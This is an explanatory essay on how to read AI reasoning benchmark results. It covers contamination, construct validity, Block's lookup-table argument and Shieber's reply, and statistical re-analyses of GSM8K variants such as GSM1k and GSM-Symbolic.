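# Does solving puzzles show that an AI system can reason? How to read benchmark results

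## What the question asks and what a test score can support

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark results are the main evidence in a long dispute over whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason. The models now solve most of the puzzles and exam problems that people set for them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically. Most of the dispute is about general reasoning, which means doing this on unfamiliar problems in many fields. Some researchers think the scores show that the models can reason in this general sense. Others suspect that the models reach the same answers by searching over text, which can mean any of three different procedures.

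### One puzzle and three kinds of search

A farmer keeps chickens and rabbits, which have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. How many of each animal are there? A person can work this out by first supposing that all 35 are chickens, which would give 70 legs, 24 too few. Replacing a chicken with a rabbit adds two legs, so there must be 12 rabbits and 23 chickens.

An AI system can print the same answer without taking any of those steps. It may recall the answer, since many textbooks and web pages repeat the puzzle with its solution. The puzzle goes back to a Chinese arithmetic book about 1,500 years old, which has pheasants instead of chickens and the same two numbers. Retrieval means producing an answer, or the pattern of one, from text seen in training. A system with a web browser may instead look the puzzle up during the test and copy what it finds. Or it may generate candidates and keep one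 that passes. There are only 36 ways to split 35 heads between two kinds of animal, and a short program can count the legs for each until it reaches 94. A checker is the procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, and an attempt budget is the number of tries, the amount of text or the money that a system may use on one problem.

Each of these calls for a different test. To detect recall, the tester changes the puzzle so that the remembered answer no longer fits. For instance, 41 heads and 108 legs gives 13 rabbits. An item changed in this controlled way is called a variant. A system that has memorised the procedure can still solve this variant by putting in the new numbers. A better test for such a system is 35 heads and 93 legs, which has no solution because both animals have an even number of legs. The memorised procedure gives eleven and a half rabbits. To prevent or detect looking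 up, the tester cuts the internet connection or reads the log of pages the system opened. Neither precaution affects a system that generates and checks answers, since a program can do this offline and can run through 42 splits as easily as 36. For that system, the tester has to cap the number of attempts, withhold the checker or pose a problem with far too many candidates to try.

Generating and checking candidate solutions is also one of the oldest accounts of reasoning in AI research. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, describes it in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google. A machine solves a new problem with two components, one that searches for solutions and one that checks whether a proposed solution is good. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver on this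 idea in the 1950s, but the number of candidates usually grows too fast to try them all. The number of routes through a list of cities, for example, grows exponentially as the list gets longer. LeCun complains that language models search too little. A plain model produces one answer, word by word, and he considers producing many answers and picking the best only a very primitive form of search. So finding that a system generated and selected candidates does not by itself count against reasoning. One also has to know how many candidates it went through and what steered it towards the good ones.

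### Training and contamination

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. They run very large amounts of text through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the correct word. To write, the model picks a word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train it to imitate answers written by experts. People also rate its outputs, and developers adjust the parameters to favour those with high ratings. LeCun points out that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so no person has to rate these outputs.

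Reasoning models grew out of a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers noticed that language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just a request to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to write out intermediate steps (called reasoning text or chain of thought) without being asked, and to use them as further input before answering. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. It works best where results are easy to check, such as whether code runs or a proof is correct. Some of the steep rise on mathematics and programming benchmarks therefore reflects what the developers trained for, so there is less reason to expect the same rise elsewhere.

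Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because benchmarks circulate on the web, where developers also collect training text. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They found that 38.2% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. They also describe a slower process with much the same effect. When many teams spend years trying to raise one score, they end up keeping the techniques that suit that particular test, even if no model has ever seen an item from it. The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning items that the test's makers keep from developers, but this only partly protects against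 the slower process, since new items of the same type reward the same techniques.

### From a score to general reasoning

Suppose a model takes a reasoning benchmark of 100 items and gets 90 right. Four claims tend to follow, each larger than the one before:

1. It answered 90% of these items correctly.
2. It can solve items of this kind.
3. It has the ability that gives the test its name.
4. It reasons in general.

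Generalising from these 100 items to others of the same kind assumes that they are a fair sample and that the model had not already seen them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. In NIST's published summary, *New Report*, benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If the items are a random sample of size *n* and the model's score is *p*, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is 3 percentage points for a score of 90 out of 100. The true figure for questions of this kind could then easily lie anywhere between 84% and 96%. Benchmark accuracy is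 less uncertain because the questions are fixed and only the variation from run to run remains. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark without it being clear which is better at that kind of question.

The same average score can also reflect different kinds of competence. NIST researchers looked at two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One used word problems about small tables, and the other used logical statements to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question and their failures were more concentrated on particular questions, which looks like a skill with gaps. On the logical statements, a model was more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on another, which looks like an unsteady skill.

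This arithmetic doesn't help if the sample is unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Of the benchmarks in the review, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. So for most published benchmarks, even the modest claim about items of this kind depends on an unchecked assumption that the sample is representative.

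### Construct validity

The next claim, that the model has the ability the test is named after, requires more than good sampling. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A tape measure can be checked against another tape measure, but no one can directly observe how extraverted a person is, so psychologists need some other way to justify their interpretation of a personality test. The classic treatment of the problem is Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 paper on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure.

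Bean and colleagues applied this standard to language model benchmarks. They started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Reasoning was a common target, at 18.5%. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Almost every article had at least one weakness. The reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 articles that two people coded independently, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies published outside conferences. Even so, its findings are a reason not to assume that a benchmark with "reasoning" in its title measures reasoning.

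Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, as their worked example. A model needs to understand the story, find the right sequence of operations and do the sums, and the score does not separate the three. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are uneasy when people read the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. That seems right, and it is useful to look for the narrowest accurate description of what any benchmark tests.

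Researchers can also use data to test whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Psychologists expect two tests of the same trait to agree (convergent validity) and to agree less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks, four of them because the best systems scored too high for the benchmark to separate them (saturation), and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. The "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks produced such similar rankings that the results barely distinguished the two categories.

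They then analysed individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave every AI system a single underlying ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two models predicted answers they had set aside. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the second ability improved prediction by 0.011 on average when one benchmark was labelled reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were labelled reasoning. So two reasoning tests differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning test differed from a knowledge test. The method can detect a difference where one exists, since the gain was 0.062 when tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with tests of whether models refuse too much.

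To predict which benchmarks would rank models alike, Desai and colleagues used both whether the benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared an answer format (multiple choice, short answers matched exactly, or free answers graded by another language model). Shared format had about twice the weight of a shared label.

If a general reasoning ability drives performance on everything, reasoning and knowledge tests should rank models similarly, and Desai and colleagues concede that their analysis does not remove such a common factor. It is equally possible that larger models with more training do better on everything for various reasons. The data fit both explanations. But a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular, because a knowledge test would have produced the same ranking.

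The last claim, that the model reasons in general, assumes that whatever produced the right answers on this test would also produce them in fields the test leaves out. This is a reasonable assumption for people, since someone who does well on hard logic problems can usually also plan a journey. Machines, however, have long been able to do one hard task without being able to do others. LeCun mentions the thirty-dollar gadget that beats its owner at chess, and the science fiction in which people tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, which ordinary software has done for decades. Similarly, NIST's researchers found that the question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models (though the writers may also have misjudged what humans find hard). The concern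 that skill at one task may not carry over to others is behind the proposal by François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, to define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

### Where researchers stand

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that the models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

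LeCun grants that language models do well at mathematics and programming. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes the explanation that in these fields "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". Everything that matters in an algebraic derivation is on the page. A driver, by contrast, has to predict what will happen on the road if the car moves left. LeCun says this takes a world model, a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. In his view, language models have no world model and so will never manage planning or everyday common sense. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In July, according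 to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he again conceded that they pass exams but denied that they would lead to real intelligence.

The mathematical results of late 2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. In November a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's language model, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports LeCun's reply that an AI which still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. His position is at least consistent, because if the reasoning in mathematics is done through symbols, no mathematical result can refute him, and evidence against his view would have to come from planning and the physical world.

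This view still calls for caution, partly because LeCun has a financial interest in it as chair of AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build world models. LeCun also told Gamble that language models have no real ability to search for an answer and that reasoning text is a very inefficient way of pushing a word predictor towards reasoning. Those claims are hard to reconcile with how well the models do in the two fields where, by LeCun's own account, reasoning is mostly handling symbols.

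Others think the reasoning is real but uneven. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) in August of that year, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, at least one of which he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He called the results extraordinarily impressive but did not think the models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have led to many more results. He expected his description to go out of date quickly.

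Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI prefers to discuss what the models can do rather than how they do it, though Bubeck also maintains that they reason as a human would. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, partly agrees about results, since AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful even though nobody can say what associations it relies on. But Mitchell also wants a system to get the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust it when they can't check its output. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Once a computer has verified a proof, how the model found it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to what one should expect from the same model on a question with no checker.

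### Reading a failure

A wrong answer needs as much interpretation as a right one. In the farmer puzzle, if the scoring program accepts only "23, 12" and the model writes "12 rabbits and 23 chickens", it gets no credit for a puzzle it has solved. Cases like this are not rare. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the Bean review required a structured output format, which can be a difficulty in itself. Desai and colleagues ran into the problem when they compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results. On ten shared benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models had to write a free answer that matched a label exactly, the correlation was 0.25. The rankings probably differed there because HELM's prompts contained examples of the expected answer and theirs did not. These figures are rough, since only three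 models appear in both collections.

A system may also have an ability that it uses only occasionally. Bean and colleagues cite experiments by Phuong and colleagues, who ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from outputs the model was unlikely to produce. A single run would usually have missed that the model could do the tasks. The harness, the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and instructions, can also affect whether a test reveals an ability. Results can also become outdated as models change. Bubeck dismisses some well-known negative results as caused by a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and all the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including critics, accepted that failures of smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones.

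This line of defence can excuse any failure by blaming the format, the prompt or the age of the model, so that no result could ever show that an ability is missing. The excuse should therefore be treated as a prediction and tested. Someone who blames the format should change it, leave the puzzle alone and run the test again. If the score recovers, the model had the ability and the first test failed to bring it out. If the score stays low after several such repairs, the simplest explanation is that the model cannot do the task. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, suggests that we should want a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A model that solves the farmer's puzzle one time in ten can find the solution, but it is too unreliable to meet that standard.

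## A machine that looks up every answer

The most extreme form of retrieval would be a machine that stored a reply to everything anyone could say to it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that such a machine could pass a conversational test of any fixed length without having any intelligence. Critics correctly replied that it would have to be larger than the universe. A similar calculation on a smaller scale can show that a language model is not working from a complete table of answers, but it does not show that the model reasons in general.

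### Block's argument

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block, a philosopher, wanted to attack the best version of this proposal, so he first repaired its weak points. One was that judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent being might choose not to. The resulting definition of intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence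 of remarks. Intelligence here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

A person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour, so a large, well-funded team could in principle list them all and keep those in which at least one party makes sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. After the judge's second sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way, only matching and copying text.

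The argument then has three premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then every system with this capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine is possible in principle, and it has this capacity.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought up every clever reply beforehand.

So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. Block calls this view psychologism. It is fairly modest, since it rules out only one way of producing replies. Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked quite differently would still count as intelligent.

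One objection is that any computer's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving would have its own intelligence, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents helped develop it. But if the lookup machine prints a good pun, a programmer wrote that pun.

Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside. He replies with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn of his method stop taking the games as evidence of genius, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. Block thinks the table is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it copies, so a table that came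 together by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would involve.

That admission leaves the third premise open to attack. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. Software could then convert the program into a table without anyone inventing the replies. Someone who considers the original program intelligent would need a reason to deny that the table is. This argument has limited bearing on how to read test scores, because a table has no answer to a question it doesn't contain, however it was made.

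### The size of the table

Block estimated how many conversations such a machine might have to store. He started with an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour-long conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that a definition must hold in every logically possible case, so even a physically impossible machine can serve as a counterexample. He also looked for ways to shrink the machine. A branching tree of replies avoids storing the same openings repeatedly, and Basic English has a vocabulary of only 850 words. Real people also get bored and misread things, so a few stored trees plus some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most of them.

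Block is right about definitions, but a test can be good evidence of thinking without defining it. McDermott reports a reply of this kind by Copeland and Proudfoot, who hold that Turing needed to claim only that machines that pass the test in the actual world think. Block's lookup machine cannot exist in the actual world, so it is not a counterexample to that claim.

Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) makes the same point with addition. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book in the room gives the sum for every possible list, so it needs 10^200 entries, more than there are atoms in the universe. A book with 10^20 entries, about the limit of what anyone could build when Levesque wrote, would almost never contain a list chosen at random. But a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions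 for carrying would be enough. Someone who memorises the pamphlet gets every sum right, and Levesque argues that this person really is adding.

### Shieber's reply

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber turned the size objection into a calculation. He traces the lookup machine to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. He agrees with Block in principle that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough, and adds that a system must also do so without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

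Block had considered a condition like this and objected that it concedes his point, since it concerns the inside of the machine. Shieber's answer is that behaviour alone can reveal whether a machine meets the condition. Block also objected that human minds, too, may only postpone an exponential explosion. Finally, he described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. He thought this computer arguably unintelligent, even though it might need no exponentially growing table, but he later told Shieber that this claim went too far.

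He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose someone claims to know that two complicated networks have different structures. A sceptic secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its layout and asks the claimant which one it was. If the networks have the same structure, the claimant can only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. Each correct answer reduces the sceptic's chance of being wrong, but no number of them amounts to a logical proof.

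Shieber treats a conversation test in the same way. He counts a system as having a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible questions. If a system falls short of this, the probability that it answers more than three quarters of *k* randomly drawn questions sensibly is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 140 million for 300. So a good result on a random sample is strong evidence about how the system would answer questions it wasn't asked.

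A lookup machine would also need to store answers to those unasked questions, and their number doubles with every extra bit of information in a question. Shieber assumes, generously, that the universe could store 10^200 bits. Since 10^200 is about 2^664, no table could cover questions containing much more than 664 bits. At roughly one bit per letter of English, this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

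Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also allowed for the time signals need to cross such a large memory, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a memory one mile in radius, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could pass for 5.6 seconds. Shieber wrote in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that passing for a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

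The calculation depends on the tester choosing questions at random and keeping them secret. If the tester sticks to topics that the programmers have prepared, the transcript looks just as impressive to an outsider but is worthless as evidence. Shieber claims only to have answered Block and leaves open whether another argument defeats the Turing test.

### A table for one arithmetic problem

The same reasoning applies to a language model, with much smaller numbers. A template for an arithmetic problem might have eight blanks: "A customer buys __ pencils at __ cents each, __ pens at __ cents each, __ erasers at __ cents each and __ rulers at __ cents each. What is the total cost?" If each blank can hold any whole number from 1 to 100, there are 100^8 = 10^16 different problems. At 100 bytes per problem, a complete table would need 10^18 bytes, or one exabyte. A model with a trillion parameters,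 stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so the table is 500,000 times larger than the model.

Even a more compact table would not fit in the model. The total never exceeds 40,000 cents, which fits in two bytes, and if the problems have a fixed order, the table needs to hold only the totals. It would still take up 20 petabytes, 10,000 times the size of the model. So if the model gets 90 out of 100 freshly drawn problems right without outside help, it must be using a rule, meaning a procedure that works out answers it has not stored.

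The size of the table depends on the number of blanks. With five blanks instead of eight, the full table at 100 bytes per problem would be one terabyte, half the size of the model. In Shieber's terms, the model's two terabytes are about 2^44 bits, so a table inside it could not cover questions with much more than 44 bits of variation, which is about nine words of ordinary English.

### Narrow rules, mixtures and clustered questions

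The rule may be very narrow. A program of a few lines could take the eight numbers in order, multiply them in pairs and add the products. It would get all 10^16 versions right without using any of the words in the problem. But if the problem were changed so that the customer then returned the rulers for a refund, the program would give the wrong total. Drawing more problems from the original template would never expose this flaw, so the tester has to change the template, as researchers have done with school arithmetic problems.

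A system can also combine rules with stored material. It might store the 10,000 products of two numbers up to 100, which takes only 20 kilobytes, then look up the four products it needs and add them. Levesque's pamphlet does something similar with single-digit sums, as do people who know their times tables, so some memorisation is compatible with reasoning. But Block's machine, with a few stored trees and a bag of tricks, is also a mixture, and a much less impressive one. Both mixtures need little storage, so the storage calculation cannot distinguish them. Shieber was arguing against a machine that had memorised every answer. To find out which mixture a model uses, researchers need altered questions or evidence from inside the model.

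Test questions can also cluster, which is easier to overlook. If a person makes up the shopping problems, most quantities will be small and most prices will be round numbers. Suppose ten values per blank cover nearly everything people write. That leaves 10^8 problems, and a table of them takes up 10 gigabytes, half a percent of the model's size. A model could store all of them and still fail on 37 pencils at 83 cents. The template allows 10^16 problems, but Shieber's bound applies only to those the tester actually draws from, which are a small fraction of the total.

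### Fixed public benchmarks

The size reply fails for a fixed public benchmark. A list of 500 items at 100 bytes each takes up 50 kilobytes, and the two-terabyte model is 40 million times larger. Even long questions with full solutions would need only a few megabytes. A system needs to store only the items on the list, however hard they are and however many others their writers could have chosen. No score on such a benchmark, however high, can therefore rule out memorisation, though this does not show that any particular model has memorised one.

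A few hundred items are enough, however, if the tester draws them at random from a space too large to store, after training has ended. A system that gets more than three quarters of 300 such items right can almost certainly solve more than half of the whole space. Replacing 300 items on a public list with fresh ones achieves much more than adding another thousand to the list. But most reasoning benchmarks have no well-defined space to draw from. Experts write the questions one at a time, and the Bean review found that random sampling is rare. Keeping such questions secret prevents memorisation but does not make them a random sample of reasoning problems.

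Fresh items also don't stop developers from training a model for a template they already know. In the shopping example, a developer could generate millions of practice problems and train a model on them until it learned to multiply in pairs and add. The model would then do well on every new problem from the template without having learned how to handle a refund.

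## School arithmetic problems rewritten with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public set of school word problems that researchers have used since 2021 to test mathematical reasoning in language models. Anyone can download the questions and answers, so a model may have seen them in training. In 2024 two teams checked for this. Scale AI, a company that produces training data, paid people to write new problems of the same kind, while researchers at Apple kept the old problems but changed the names and numbers. The best models of the time did about as well as before, but some smaller ones scored several points lower. The Apple team also added an irrelevant remark to each problem, and every model did much worse, though later work suggests that many such remarks are ambiguous.

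### The original problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of about 8,500 problems that people wrote for OpenAI, with 1,319 of them set aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, or six each. The team estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors and thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

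In 2021, language models could not reliably solve the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test. The largest model that Cobbe and colleagues used, a version of GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model trained in the ordinary way on the GSM8K practice problems would need 10^16 parameters, nearly 60,000 times as many, to solve 80% of the test. They did better by having the model write 100 solutions to each problem and training a second model to pick the best, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. By June 2024, the top models' reported scores were above 95%, but the models might have learned the test rather than school mathematics.

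### Newly written problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe how they made GSM1k, the Scale AI set, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This check and a further audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205. They kept the set private.

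Comparing scores on the old and new problems is only useful if both sets are equally hard. When 19 people tried to find the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. The new set may therefore be slightly easier, so difficulty probably doesn't explain a lower score on it.

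| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

### Judging a drop

Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. For a score near 90% on 1,200 items, the standard error √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,200), or 0.87 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between scores on two independent sets of this size is √(0.87² + 0.87²), or 1.22 points. About 95% of chance differences are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so a gap under about 2.4 points could be due to chance. For scores near 50%, this limit rises to 4 points.

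GPT-4o's loss of 0.2 points is therefore noise, but Phi-3, Llama 3 and Yi lost too much for noise to explain. Gemini's gain also exceeds the limit, which is about 3.2 points for a score near 80%. But Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, so one or two should cross the limit in each direction by chance. Two models did significantly better on the new problems, which fits that estimate, but 17 did significantly worse, which is too many to be chance.

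The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. It doesn't account for the effect of the prompt, which can be larger. With one standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on the old problems and 21.7% on the new ones. With another, it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, so a small gain became a clear drop. Llama 3's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 with the second prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities also tended to lose more points on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36 and there were clear exceptions. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training it on the test problems, for example by training on very similar problems or by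 releasing whichever version scores best. Even the models that lost most could not have relied only on memorised answers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

GSM1k, like any new set of problems of a familiar type, can detect leaked answers, but it can't show whether a model's skill is limited to that type. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that a model that has seen three such problems may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

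### Redrawn names and numbers

At Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could change, gave each a range, and added conditions so that the answer would still be a sensible whole number. One template reads roughly like this: "[Name] gets out toys for her [relative]: *x* building blocks, *y* stuffed animals and *z* stacking rings. With a new tube of bouncy balls, she has *t* toys. How many bouncy balls are in the tube?" The answer is *t* − *x* − *y* − *z*. Here is the original next to an example of what the template can produce:

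| | Original | Template's range | New instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 57 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 24 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 38 |
| All toys | 62 | 100–500 | 240 |
| Bouncy balls (answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 121 |

The team generated 50 problems from each template, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them. Phi-2's score fell from 53.0% on the 100 original problems to 41.4% on the new ones, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. The strongest models' scores changed little. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, went from 96.0% to 92.7% and from 93.0% to 94.5%, respectively. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted these results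 as a sign that the models imitate solution steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that the scores on the original problems come from only 100 questions. A score of 90% therefore has a standard error of 3 points, no matter how many new versions are tested. They found no significant difference between the original and new problems for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did better. Some of these four differences may not be real, because Apple's table gives two of the four models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores as their chat versions, although their GSM8K scores differ by 17 and 13 points. This looks like a copying error. The variation between versions is also unsurprising,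 since any model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes will do better on some sets of 100 questions than on others.

The new numbers can also make the sums harder. The toy template cannot produce the original problem, because its smallest total is 100 and the original total is 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, but one template isn't enough to tell how much of the total loss comes from arithmetic.

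Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted in a later version of their paper that the score drops they reported are not significant under these assumptions, but they did not think extensive statistical testing added much to their main point. This is a weak reply, because a claim that scores fell needs evidence that they fell by more than chance would explain.

### Matched pairs

Ivanova and colleagues had average scores but not results for individual problems, so they had to treat the old and new problems as unrelated sets. Comparing the results on each problem with those on its rewritten version is a more precise test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a similar paired comparison when two models answer the same questions.

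Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,200 original problems and 88% on one new version of each. If the two sets were unrelated, this 2-point gap would be within noise. But the problems are paired, and in most pairs the model gets both versions right or both wrong, which gives no evidence about the effect of the change. Suppose it solves only the original in *b* = 36 of the *n* = 1,200 pairs and only the new version in *c* = 12. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 2 points, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or 0.57 points, so the gap is 3.5 standard errors from zero. Pairing helps because a hard problem is usually hard in both versions, so it no longer matters whether the set contains many hard problems.

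A model that fails one version of a problem will often fail the others, so it is a mistake to treat 50 versions as 50 independent problems. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same item.

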